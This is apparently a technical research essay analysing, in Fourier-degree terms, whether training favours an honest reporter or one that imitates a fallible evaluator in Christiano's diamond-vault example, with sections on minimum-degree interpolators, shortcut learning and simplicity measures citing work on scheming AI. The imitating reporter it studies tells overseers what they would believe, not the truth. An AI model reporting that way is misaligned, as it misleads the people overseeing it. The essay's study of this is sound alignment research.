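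If the policies differ on 1% of situations, this gap is at most 20 percentage points. For example, if half of honesty's weight lay above some degree, at least 30% of the imitation's weight would too. The weaker form of the conjecture, that honesty has substantially more high-degree weight than imitation, can therefore hold only if the evaluator is wrong fairly often or a gap of under 20 points counts as substantial.

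These limits don't make the imitation safe. Weight counts every situation equally, and the 1% on which the policies differ may include every situation in which a thief takes the diamond.

### The correction

The correction is the function c(x) = f(x)g(x), which is −1 where the two policies differ and +1 elsewhere. Multiplying the imitation's answer by the correction gives the honest answer. If a network learns the imitation easily, any remaining difficulty lies in the correction. Once a network imitates the evaluator, its remaining errors can serve as examples of the correction. This doesn't prove that gradient descent will learn the imitation first and then the correction. A product can also be harder to learn than its factors, as parity shows.

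The correction, f − g, almost always has high degree if the evaluator is usually right. O'Donnell states that a function of degree k, unless it is 0 everywhere, is nonzero on at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs. The correction is nonzero only where the policies disagree. If they disagree on 1% of situations, f − g must have degree at least 7, because a function of degree 6 would be nonzero on at least 1.6% of inputs. If the imitation has degree 6 or less, the honest policy must then have degree at least 7. If the policies disagree on one situation in a million, the minimum degree of f − g rises to 20.

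So honesty can literally be high-degree just because the evaluator rarely makes mistakes. But in the 1% case, at most 4% of honesty's weight lies above degree 6.

### A correction triggered by seven inputs

Suppose the vault has seven safeguards, such as a camera, an alarm and a door sensor. Let xᵢ be −1 if safeguard i has failed and +1 if it is working. Each fails half the time, independently of the others. The evaluator reaches the wrong verdict only when all seven have failed, which happens in one situation in 128. The correction is then

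c(x) = 1 − (2/128)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)⋯(1 − x₇).

If all seven inputs are −1, every bracket equals 2, so their product is 128 and the correction is −1. If any input is +1, its bracket is 0, so the product is 0 and the correction is +1. Multiplying out the brackets gives Bun's expansion of the logical AND. The constant term is 126/128, and each of the other 127 products has a coefficient of 2/128 or −2/128.

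The correction has degree 7, but it also contains each of the seven inputs as a separate term. x₁ equals the correction in 65 of the 128 input combinations and differs from it in 63, so its coefficient is 2/128, or about 0.016. A parity of seven inputs equals x₁ in 64 combinations and differs from it in the other 64. The correction therefore has leap 1, while the parity has leap 7.

Suppose a learner has to find these seven inputs among 100. It could estimate each input's coefficient by averaging the product of the input and the correction. With 260,000 examples, the sampling error is about 0.002, which is small enough to distinguish a coefficient of 0.016 from 0 for all 100 inputs.

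A learner that already computes the imitation needs far fewer examples if it looks only at its own mistakes. In each mistake, all seven relevant inputs are −1, while an irrelevant input is −1 only half the time. After 20 mistakes, which take about 2,560 examples to collect, the chance that any of the 93 irrelevant inputs has been −1 every time is below one in 10,000.

This shortcut fails for a parity of seven inputs. A learner that always answers "yes" makes mistakes on half the examples, but among those mistakes, any six of the seven inputs still take all their combinations equally often. The learner must still choose among about 16 billion sets of seven.

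The seven-input correction becomes harder to learn as it becomes rarer. With 20 safeguards instead of seven, all of them fail together about once in a million situations, so collecting 20 mistakes takes about 21 million examples. The difficulty here is a shortage of examples, not of computation, so developers could help by constructing more situations in which every safeguard has failed.

Someone still has to label those situations correctly. If the evaluator provides the labels, they match the imitation even when the evaluator is wrong, so the learner appears to make no mistakes and the correction appears to be +1 everywhere. This is a serious obstacle to learning honesty, but it would be just as serious if the correction depended on a single input.

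### A correction that would behave like a parity

A correction can also be hard to learn in the way a parity is. Suppose that once all seven safeguards have failed, a thief has ten chances to swap the real diamond for a replica, or to swap it back. Ten further inputs record what the thief does, with −1 for a swap and +1 for none. The real diamond ends up on the pedestal if the number of swaps is even, so the honest answer in these cases is the parity of the ten inputs. The evaluator can't see any of the swaps and always answers "yes" when all seven safeguards have failed. If any safeguard works, the evaluator is always right.

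Let T be 1 when all seven safeguards have failed and 0 otherwise, and let P be the product of the ten exchange inputs. The correction is

c = 1 − T + TP.

Expanding T gives products of safeguard inputs, including each safeguard on its own with a coefficient of 1/128. The term TP adds only products that contain all ten exchange inputs, so no product contains just some of them. A learner could therefore find the safeguards from its mistakes, much as before, but would then have to discover all ten exchange inputs at once.

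A system that ignored the exchanges would be wrong in only one situation in 256, or 0.4%, but inside the region it would be wrong half the time. Even if developers trained it only on situations from the region, with plenty of correct labels, gradient descent would still have to search for the ten inputs.

The comparison with parity holds for this example, but it depends on several assumptions. The honest answer must depend on the exact number of hidden reversals, the learner must see those reversals but not their running result, and each reversal must have a probability of about one half. The agreement bound allows all this because the region is small. Nothing suggests that real evaluators' mistakes usually have this structure.

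### Situations that training never covers

The bound depends on how often the policies differ over all situations. The training data can't provide that number if it leaves out some kinds of situation. In Christiano's problem, the honest policy and the imitation agree on the whole training set. That agreement doesn't justify setting e to 0 in the formula and concluding that honesty has no weight above degree d.

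*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version of the problem, in which one input xᵢ is always +1 during training. Adding (1 − xᵢ)Δ(x) to a function then changes nothing on the training data, whatever function Δ is, because 1 − xᵢ is always 0. When xᵢ becomes −1, that factor is 2 and the added term can change the answer completely.

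For example, let x₁ be +1 when a weak AI operates the vault and −1 when a strong one does, and suppose training includes only the weak AI. Let x₂ record whether the camera shows a diamond. The imitation always answers x₂. The honest answer is x₂ when the weak AI is in charge, but when the strong AI takes over it is P, the parity of ten other inputs. The honest policy over all situations is

f = (x₂ + x₁x₂ + P − x₁P)/2.

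Each of the four products has a quarter of the weight, so half the weight lies at degrees 10 and 11. The two policies never differ during training, but they differ in a quarter of all situations, because P differs from x₂ in half of the situations that involve the strong AI. With the correct value of e, the bound implies that at least 25% of honesty's weight lies at degree 1 or below, which is exactly the weight on x₂.

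The developers can't calculate this value, because they would need honest answers to questions they don't know how to judge. Although P has high degree, the amount of computation needed to search for it doesn't matter here, because the training data contain no information about P. Even a learner with unlimited computing power couldn't infer P from them.

### Situations that are not equally common

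Even when training covers every situation, some occur much more often than others. If each of the ten exchanges happens independently only 1% of the time, its input averages 0.98, and the product of all ten averages 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. A system that always answers "yes" would be right 91% of the time inside the region. So a low-degree imitation can agree with a parity far more often than chance when the inputs are uneven.

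*Interaction is necessary for distributed learning with privacy or communication constraints* (2019) describes this effect in general terms. It defines the Fourier coefficients of a distribution of inputs as the averages of the products under that distribution. If any of these averages other than the constant's is nonzero, some pairs of different products are correlated.

For independent but uneven inputs, O'Donnell builds a Fourier expansion from inputs rescaled to average 0, and Parseval's identity still holds. In this expansion, the parity of the ten rare exchanges has about two thirds of its weight at degree 0, because its average is about 0.82 and 0.82² is about 0.67. On uniform inputs, all of its weight is at degree 10. Its degree is 10 in both cases, because O'Donnell defines degree for uneven inputs as the smallest k for which the function is a sum of functions of at most k inputs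 each. But the share of a function's weight at high degrees depends on how common each situation is.

A version of the agreement bound holds for every distribution. If we approximate the honest policy f by (1 − 2e)g, the average squared error is

1 − 2(1 − 2e)² + (1 − 2e)² = 4e(1 − e).

This calculation doesn't require the inputs to be independent. If an imitation of degree d agrees with honesty on all but a fraction e of the situations that occur, then products of at most d inputs can approximate honesty this well.

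### Truth, appearance and mistake

The choice of inputs matters even more, because it can reverse which policy has the higher degree. Let t be +1 if the diamond is on the pedestal and −1 if it isn't. Let m be −1 if the evaluator is mistaken and +1 if not. The appearance a, meaning what the evaluator concludes, is then tm. In the case of the tampered camera, the diamond is gone and the evaluator is mistaken, so t and m are both −1, a is +1, and the evaluator says "yes".

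The honest answer is t, and the imitation's answer is a = tm. Since m² = 1, multiplying both sides by m gives t = am. Any two of t, a and m determine the third, so any two can serve as the inputs.

| Inputs | Honest answer | Imitation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance a and mistake m | am, degree 2 | a, degree 1 | m, degree 1 |
| Truth t and mistake m | t, degree 1 | tm, degree 2 | m, degree 1 |
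| Truth t and appearance a | t, degree 1 | a, degree 1 | ta, degree 2 |

All three rows describe the same four situations and the same answers. If the inputs are appearance and mistake, honesty looks like a small parity function, as the conjecture requires. Imitation looks like one instead if the inputs are truth and mistake, because predicting what people will say then requires knowing both what is true and how people go wrong.

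The same reversal happens with more than two inputs. In the parity of x₁, …, x₁₀, we can replace x₁ with a new input y equal to the product of all ten. The parity is then just y, which has degree 1, while x₁ becomes the product of y and the other nine inputs, which has degree 10. The replacement loses no information, and if the old inputs were uniform and independent, the new ones are too. An exercise in O'Donnell covers the general rule that an invertible change of inputs of this kind moves a function's coefficients to different products without changing their values. So any parity has degree 1 under some choice of inputs.

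The agreement bound still applies after such a change. If all combinations of t and m are equally common, the evaluator is mistaken half the time and the bound restricts neither policy. Now suppose the evaluator is mistaken only 1% of the time, and the diamond is present half the time whether or not the evaluator is mistaken. In terms of a and m, honesty is still the product am, but m averages 0.98, so 0.98a is a good approximation. In the expansion for uneven inputs, honesty's weight is split exactly at the bound's limit, with 96% on a alone and the remaining 4% on the product of a with the rescaled version of m.

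Describing honesty in terms of different inputs doesn't make it easy to learn. A network that receives x₁, …, x₁₀ still has to learn their product, even if we call that product y. The relevant inputs are the ones the learner can use when training starts. For a network trained from scratch on camera footage, these might be pixels. The reporter in the vault example instead reads the predictor's calculations, which could include a record of where the diamond is. A predictor that forecasts the effect of ten hidden exchanges probably keeps such a record, since what happens next may depend on which object is on the pedestal. If it does, the final entry in the record is t, and the predictor has already computed the difficult parity before the reporter's training begins.

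A predictor might also represent t, a and m separately. These features are not independent, because a always equals tm, so honesty can be written as either t or am. Writing it as am gives degree 2, even though t alone is enough and has degree 1. We would need experiments on language models to find out which features they actually represent.

### Making the claim precise

The claim that honesty is high-degree is neither true nor false until someone specifies the function, the inputs and the situations. Specifying the function means choosing the questions and defining the correct answer to each, including in cases that people can't judge. The inputs could be raw sensor readings or features inside a particular network. Specifying the situations means assigning a probability to every combination of inputs, including those that never occur in training. In the vault example, each of these choices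 can change whether the claim is true.

The claim also needs a specific degree and a specific amount of weight that must lie above it. It could be about the honest answer over all situations or only about the correction. If the correction is rare, most of the weight of c is on the constant term, so it's more informative to study the correct answer within the region where the evaluator goes wrong.

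One claim would be precise enough to test: over the situations in which people actually use the vault's AI, the best approximation to the answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" built from products of at most five of 100 named features of the predictor has an average squared error of at least 0.1. The claim uses squared error instead of weight because the features of a real network are correlated, so the weight on each product is no longer well defined. If the claim were true and the best such approximation to the imitation had a much smaller error, the two policies would really differ in degree for that predictor. By the agreement bound for arbitrary distributions, an imitation made only of such products would also have to differ from the honest policy in at least 2.6% of those situations.

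## Which rule do networks learn when a simple and a complex one fit the same data?

If one input never changes during training, many functions fit the data perfectly, and the honest policy and the imitation may be two of them. Researchers have studied which function a network learns, using small networks whose Fourier coefficients they can measure. Some experiments use rules that agree on every training example, and others use rules that agree on most of them.

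### The minimum-degree interpolator

In their work on unseen inputs, Abbe and colleagues train a network on every input in one part of the input space and on none in the rest. They call any function that is correct on every training input an interpolator. After training, they compute the network's Fourier coefficients over all inputs, including the withheld ones, to see which interpolator it has learned. The network outputs a real number, so an interpolator may take values other than +1 and −1 on withheld inputs.

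To rank interpolators, they list each function's weight at every degree, starting with the highest. For the majority of three bits, the list is 1/4, 0, 3/4, 0. The function with less weight at the highest degree comes first, and ties are decided by the next degree down. Every training set has exactly one first-ranked interpolator, called the minimum-degree interpolator. If two different interpolators tied for first, their average would also fit the data and would rank ahead of both. It would have less weight at some degree and no more at any other, because the square of an average of two unequal numbers is smaller than the average of their squares.

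Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is always +1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is x₂ + x₃x₄. The function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ also fits the data and has the same degree, but it puts more weight on degree-2 terms than necessary. When x₁ becomes −1, the target changes sign but the minimum-degree interpolator doesn't, so its output is the negative of the correct value.

Training can also leave out a combination of inputs. Suppose the target is the majority of three voters, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always 0, which means that x₁x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. Substituting this into the majority's expansion removes the triple product and leaves

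(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2,

which has degree 2. If voters 1 and 2 do both vote −1, this function equals 2x₃ − 1, so its sign follows voter 3, although the other two have already decided the majority.

### Models that provably learn it

Abbe and colleagues prove that a random features model learns the minimum-degree interpolator. This is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. With d inputs, a typical hidden unit has a squared coefficient of about 1/dᵏ on any given product of k inputs. To give such a product a coefficient of 1, the squares of the output weights must add up to something of order dᵏ. Gradient descent that starts with all output weights at zero reaches the interpolator for which this sum is smallest. Ignoring constants, it therefore minimises

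(weight at degree 0) + d × (weight at degree 1) + d² × (weight at degree 2) + …

With 100 inputs, a unit of weight at degree 2 adds 100 times as much to this total as a unit at degree 1. As the number of inputs, d, grows, high-degree weight that isn't needed to fit the data disappears from the solution.

The theorem assumes a very large number of hidden units, and a target and a withheld region that depend on a fixed number of inputs. It also restricts the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, in a way that excludes the common ReLU. With ReLU units, a product of three inputs is about as hard to fit as a product of four. When Abbe and colleagues held x₀ fixed during training, a ReLU model learned x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ with equal coefficients instead of the shorter product alone.

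They also prove results for linear networks, which have no activation function. These networks compute only linear functions, so they can lower the degree only by replacing a frozen input with a constant. At the start of training, the constant added at the output changes quickly, while every other parameter changes at a rate proportional to its small starting values. The constant therefore accounts for the frozen input's contribution before the other parameters change much. The proofs cover networks in which each input has its own chain of weights and, under a condition on the starting weights, fully connected networks with two layers. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper fully connected networks, and an experiment with four layers supports this.

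### Transformers

For transformers there is only experimental evidence. Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 15 inputs on three targets, ten times each.

| Target | Combination missing from training | Minimum-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = −1 | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
| x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀ | x₀x₁x₂ = −1 | x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ |
| sum of the 15 products of three neighbouring inputs, in a circle | x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1 | the same sum, with smaller products in place of x₀x₁x₂ |

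In all three cases the transformer learned a function very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. For the circular target, the transformer's average squared error over all inputs was 8.14, compared with 8 for the exact minimum-degree interpolator. Abbe and colleagues then added a penalty whenever reordering the inputs changed the network's output. The network mostly recovered the missing product, and the error fell to 0.95. So developers who know a symmetry of the intended function can counteract the bias, at least in this case.

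The bias was weaker in multilayer perceptrons than in the transformer, and weaker at higher learning rates. Abbe and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call leakage. If the target is x₀x₁ and x₀ is frozen at +1 during training, x₁ and x₀x₁ are equal on the training data, so every mixture (1 − α)x₁ + αx₀x₁ fits. The leakage is α, which is 0 for the minimum-degree interpolator, x₁, and 1 for the target. It stayed below 0.5 in their test of learning rates.

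Irrelevant inputs also affect which rule a network learns. When a transformer received only the four inputs of a parity function, with one of them frozen, it learned almost the full parity. When the researchers added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the product of the three unfrozen inputs instead.

One exception involves causal attention, which most language models use and which lets each position in a sequence draw only on itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues tried eight arrangements of inputs, and a causal transformer without explicit position information had leakages of 0.55 and 0.47 for two of them. When x₀ becomes −1, a leakage of 0.55 gives −0.1x₁, which has the target's sign but is close to zero. With explicit position information, the largest leakage was 0.17. So causal attention alone doesn't remove the bias, but results from other transformers may not carry over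 exactly to causal ones.

### Inputs with more than two values

The bias is much less general when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe prove that random features models still learn an interpolator of the lowest possible degree if their activation is a suitable polynomial and their random weights are extremely small (*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, 2024). They prove the same for ordinary random weights when the inputs are complex numbers evenly spaced around a circle, of which +1 and −1 are the simplest case.

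For other inputs the result can fail even on trivial targets. In one of their examples, the target is the constant 1, and x₁ is always 1 in training while the other inputs take at least three values. A random features model with a quadratic activation learns (2/5)x₁ + 3/5 instead of the constant.

They also trained a transformer on x₁x₂ with inputs of −1, 0 or 1, where at least one of the two relevant inputs was always 1. The linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits these data. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the transformer's coefficients instead settled close to those of

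(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²) / 2,

which has degree 4. On these inputs, however, the formula is just the smaller of x₁ and x₂. It gives −1 if either input is −1, and otherwise 0 if either is 0. The transformer thus learned a rule with a short description and a high degree. At a tenth of that learning rate, the coefficients hadn't settled after six million steps, but they were not heading for the linear function either.

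### The bias applied to the vault

As in Christiano's problem, the competing rules in these experiments agree on every training example. When training in the vault example includes only the weak AI, the minimum-degree interpolator is x₂, which records what the camera shows. A network with this bias would therefore learn the imitation.

The same bias can favour honesty when the network receives different inputs. If it receives the truth t and the evaluator's mistake m, and the evaluator is never mistaken in training, the minimum-degree interpolator is t. If it receives the truth t and the appearance a, which are equal throughout training, the minimum-degree interpolator is (t + a)/2. This equals 0 whenever truth and appearance differ, so it matches neither the honest policy nor the policy of reporting appearances. The researchers chose the inputs in the experiments, whereas a reporter attached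 to a trained predictor starts from features the predictor has learned.

Training data may also leave out situations in which many things happen at once. Abbe and colleagues prove that if at most r inputs are −1 in training, exactly one function of degree r or less fits the data, whatever the target is. Suppose the thief has ten chances to swap the diamond, and training includes every situation with up to three swaps but none with more. The honest answer is a parity of ten inputs, but a function of degree 3 gives the same answers throughout training. After four or more swaps, this function is always negative, so its sign is correct only when the number of swaps is odd. In an experiment on the parity of 15 inputs, the fewer −1s the training data allowed, the less of the full parity a multilayer perceptron learned.

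### Rules that differ on some training examples

Developers may have some examples on which the honest answer and the imitation differ. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) study a similar situation in *Complexity Matters*. Their training data contain a core feature, which always equals the label, and a simpler spurious feature, which equals it in a share p of the examples. The two features depend on separate inputs. In one comparison, the core feature is a parity of ten inputs and the spurious feature a parity of four. In another, they are the signs (+1 or −1) of staircase functions of degrees 14 and 7. In both cases p is 90%, and a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden units trains on fresh examples at every step. To measure which feature the network relies on, the researchers test it on inputs where the two features agree only half the time.

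With parities, the network's correlation with the spurious feature rises early, while its correlation with the core feature stays near zero. The core feature becomes dominant much later. The network learns the spurious feature first because of the Fourier gap. At the start of training, the part of the gradient that identifies a core input is half the majority function's Fourier coefficient on nine inputs. For a spurious input, it is p − 1/2 times the coefficient on three inputs. With 21 inputs in total and p = 90%, the spurious signal is about 25 times as large as the core signal.

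With staircases, there is no such separation. The network learns both features at the same time, starting with their smaller products.

### How the spurious feature delays the core feature

The spurious feature indicates the correct label on a share p of examples. Once the network has learned this feature, it assigns probability p to the label the feature indicates. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong label, which is 1 − p when the feature is right and p when it is wrong. This probability averages 2p(1 − p) across examples, compared with 1/2 for a network that has learned nothing. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the gradient on the core feature shrinks to 4p(1 − p) times its initial size.

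| Examples on which the features agree | Core gradient that remains |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 96% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

In the experiments, the time needed to learn the core feature changed little until the spurious feature agreed with it on about 80% of examples, and then increased sharply. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. The network still learned the core feature perfectly when the two features agreed on 99% of examples.

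With unlimited data, a small share of correctly labelled exceptions to the simple rule was enough for networks to eventually learn the more complex one. Without exceptions, as in the experiments on withheld inputs, longer training creates no pressure to switch rules. Limited data gave intermediate results, and many of the parity runs on a fixed set of 20,000 examples ended with a low correlation with the core feature.

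### What remains of the spurious feature

Qiu and colleagues found that learning the core feature didn't erase the spurious one. Some hidden units kept large weights on the spurious inputs while others learned the core feature. When the two features agreed on 90% of examples, the spurious feature remained easy to read from the hidden units after long training, even with a penalty on large weights. When they agreed on about 60%, it gradually faded. The spurious feature persists because a small contribution from a feature that is usually right still reduces the average loss as long as the network's confidence in the core feature is limited.

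Retraining only the last layer on balanced examples removed most of this contribution. In the parity task, it lowered the average output weight of the spurious units from 0.97 to 0.01, while the core units kept a weight of 0.57. By analogy, a system that has learned to answer honestly might still contain a working imitation of its evaluator. To suppress that imitation, developers might need examples on which its answers differ from the honest ones.

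Some methods try to find such examples automatically. They stop training early, assume the network's mistakes mark the cases where the spurious feature fails, and give those cases more weight in a second round. This works for the parities, which the network learns one after the other. For a harder pair of staircases, with degrees 14 and 10, the overlap between the flagged examples and the real exceptions (the number in both groups divided by the number in either) never reached one half. A network's early mistakes therefore reveal the correction only if the network learns the imitation well before the honest answer.

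### Labels with systematic errors

In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the core feature is by definition the one that always matches the labels. Honesty is the core feature if someone checks every label against the facts. If the labels come from an evaluator who is wrong in 1% of cases, imitating the evaluator becomes the core feature, and honesty becomes a spurious feature that matches the labels 99% of the time.

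Further training would then favour imitation, even if honesty had the lower degree. A low-degree honest policy might still appear first and stay for a long time, because the rare mistakes would provide little training signal. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this case. Their features also depend on separate inputs, whereas an honest reporter and an imitating one respond to much of the same evidence, such as a thief in plain view.

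### Predictivity and availability

A network may also rely on a feature for reasons unrelated to degree. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). A shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the core feature.

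In their synthetic data, each feature is a number embedded in a 100-dimensional input. The core feature indicates the correct label 90% of the time. The researchers make the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal by a constant. They define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier, so a network that uses the shortcut only as much as is optimal has no bias. When the shortcut was correct 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than was optimal. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and linear networks had relatively little.

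The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was more reliable. Hermann and colleagues also increased the bias in more natural images by making the shortcut more available.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measure how predictive and how available features are in image datasets such as Waterbirds, where 95% of the water birds in the training set appear against water. They estimate availability with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats training as fitting a fixed set of patterns, each at its own speed. The shortcuts were less predictive than the core features but closer to the patterns that networks learn fastest.

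Lim and colleagues' theory also predicts shortcuts in linear networks. Hermann and colleagues had proved that availability causes no bias in these networks, but they assumed that examples in the same group are almost identical. Lim and colleagues allow more variation within groups and consider groups of unequal size. The feature shared by the largest group then keeps a disproportionate influence even after training has converged.

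In the vault, camera footage might be highly available because it fills most of the input, whatever the degree of the honest answer. But a trained predictor might represent the diamond's location so strongly that the truth is more available than the appearance. Pretraining had a similar effect in image experiments by Qiu and colleagues. Networks that started from random weights failed to learn the core feature of Waterbirds at all, while pretrained networks often had it in an easily readable form from the start and relied less on the spurious feature throughout training. Honesty may therefore be easier to learn for a reporter built on a pretrained predictor than results from randomly initialised networks suggest, if pretraining has made the truth at least as available as the appearance.

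## Do measures of complexity agree on which behaviour is simpler?

People who try to predict what training will produce often say that networks prefer simple behaviours, but low degree is only one meaning of "simple". The transformer that Pushkin and colleagues trained, for example, learned a rule with a short description instead of one with a lower degree. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague". Participants rarely specify which kind of simplicity they mean, or how training is supposed to select for it.

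### What each measure takes as given

The degree of a function depends on the choice of inputs, and its weight at each degree also depends on how common each input is. Average sensitivity depends on both too. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) defines it as the average number of bits that would change a function's output if flipped alone. This is the sum of flipping probabilities that came to 3 for the parity of three bits and 1.5 for their majority.

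Description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. This length depends on the programming language. An interpreter lets one general-purpose language run programs written in another, so switching languages changes the length by at most the size of the interpreter. Theorists often ignore this constant, but Carlsmith rightly doubts that it is always harmless. An interpreter can take thousands of bits, which may be more than the whole difference in description length between two behaviours.

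Carlsmith also separates two measures of simplicity that others tend to mix. The first is the length of the program we would get by rewriting a network's algorithm in a language such as Python, a notion he attributes to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The second is the number of parameters the network uses to run the algorithm. Counting parameters doesn't require a programming language, but it does require a particular network and a way to tell which parameters are in use. Carlsmith finds it plausible that training favours algorithms that use few parameters, because the network can use the remaining parameters to improve its score in other ways. He warns against using "simpler" to mean "more probable", which would make the claim that training prefers simple behaviours true by definition, so it would predict nothing.

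A circuit computes a function by combining bits in gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Both measures depend on which gates are allowed. Running time is the number of steps a program takes on a given machine, and a short program can be very slow.

A function's share of parameter space is the probability that a network with random weights computes it, which depends on the architecture and the distribution of the weights. Such probabilities are too small to measure by sampling random networks, so *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) starts from a trained network and estimates the volume of nearby parameter settings that behave almost identically.

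Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, looks at how such a volume shrinks. Suppose a network's parameters are at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient λ by the relation

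V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ for small ε,

leaving out a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases. If we halve ε, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ. The coefficient is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to halve the error. With two parameters and the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the loss stays near zero along both axes, and λ is only 1/4. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution. Its value depends on the architecture and the data distribution, but not on smooth changes in how we label the parameters.

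The local learning coefficient and the parameter count are properties of a particular setting of the parameters, while degree, description length and circuit size are properties of the function the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different learning coefficients.

Learnability takes the most as given: an architecture, starting weights, a training procedure, and a distribution of inputs and labels.

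### Four test functions

Each function below takes 101 bits, an odd number so that the majority can't tie. The sparse parity multiplies ten of these bits. The random lookup table assigns a coin-flip output to each of the 2¹⁰¹ (about 2.5 × 10³⁰) possible inputs. Circuits are built from two-input gates of any kind. Running time is the number of bits read plus the number of table entries retrieved. Learning means gradient descent on uniform inputs. The numbers in brackets rank the functions from simplest (1) to most complex (4).

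| Measure | Sparse parity | Parity of all bits | Majority | Random lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 10 (1) | 101 (2) | 101 (2) | 101, almost certainly (2) |
| Average sensitivity | 10 (2) | 101 (4) | 8.0 (1) | about 50 (3) |
| Description length beyond a short fixed program | 45 bits (3) | none (1) | none (1) | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ bits (4) |
| Circuit size | 9 gates (1) | 100 gates (2) | under 500 gates (3) | about 2.5 × 10²⁸ gates (4) |
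| Circuit depth | 4 (1) | 7 (2) | a few dozen (3) | about 100 (4) |
| Running time | about 10 steps (1) | about 100 steps (2) | about 100 steps (2) | about 100 steps (2) |
| Share of parameter space | below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | unknown | below 4 × 10⁻³¹ | typically about 2^(−2.5 × 10³⁰) or less (4) |
| Learnability | about 10¹⁸ steps by the leap conjecture (2 or 3) | very hard from Gaussian starting weights (2 or 3) | easy (1) | impossible without seeing almost every input (4) |

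The local learning coefficient has no row because it has no value until someone specifies a network and a parameter setting.

### Why the rankings differ

The sparse parity has the lowest degree and the smallest circuit, and its description is only 45 bits longer than that of the majority, yet it is far harder to learn. Description length and circuit size measure the finished function, whereas learnability also depends on the search for it. The search is hard because a network that has found nine of the ten relevant bits predicts no better than one that has found none. A circuit designer who already knows the ten bits can connect them with nine gates.

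The majority needs about fifty times as many gates, but each input by itself has a correlation of about 0.08 with the output. With 10,000 examples, a learner can estimate these correlations to within about 0.01, and a vote weighted by the estimates is right about 96% of the time. The majority has the lowest average sensitivity because about 64% of its weight lies on single inputs. It still has the maximum degree, 101, because the product of all 101 bits has a small nonzero coefficient.

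The parity of all bits needs a circuit eleven times as large as the sparse parity does, but its description is shorter because it doesn't have to specify which bits to include. Networks with Gaussian starting weights still have trouble learning the parity of all bits.

Whether majority or full parity needs the larger circuit depends on which gates are allowed. With two-input gates, parity needs fewer gates than majority. If a single gate can take a vote of all its inputs, majority needs only one gate and parity needs more. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed small depth need exponentially many gates to compute parity. A unit in a neural network is more like a voting gate than a two-input gate, so the usual method of counting two-input gates may be the wrong measure for networks.

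Running time barely distinguishes the majority from the random table, because a computer with the table in memory only has to read the 101 bits and retrieve one entry. Storing the table, however, takes an enormous amount of memory. By average sensitivity, the random table is even simpler than the full parity, since flipping one input bit changes the table's output only about half the time but always changes the parity.

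The sparse parity and the random table are also hard to learn for different reasons. The parity takes too much computation to find, while examples from the random table contain no information about its remaining entries.

The limits on the share of parameter space follow from symmetry. Suppose a fully connected network draws its first-layer weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Swapping two inputs of a function or reversing the sign of one then gives an equally probable function. There are about 38 trillion parities of ten bits, counting both signs, and all are equally probable, so each can have a share of at most about 1 in 38 trillion. Reversing inputs also turns the majority into 2¹⁰¹ equally probable functions, so none can have a share above 4 × 10⁻³¹. For the full parity, reversing an input only reverses the output, which gives no useful limit. These are only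 upper limits, so they don't show that random networks compute parities more often than the majority.

### Networks with short descriptions

The gap between having a short description and being easy to find also appears in research on minimum description length (MDL). This approach chooses the network that minimises

(bits to describe the network) + (bits to describe the data, given the network's predictions).

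*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) proves that when a short program generates the data, the shortest network that fits them usually predicts new cases correctly. For example, if n random numbers between 1 and N are labelled as prime or not prime, the shortest network that fits the labels has an error rate of at most order ln(N)/n. A network that always answered "not prime" would be wrong in about one in ln(N) cases, so the result becomes informative once n is much larger than ln(N)². The proof relies on the fact that few networks have short descriptions, so a moderate number of examples eliminates almost all the wrong ones. The same kind of counting showed earlier that 64 examples determine a ten-bit parity. Neither argument gives an efficient way to find the right network or parity.

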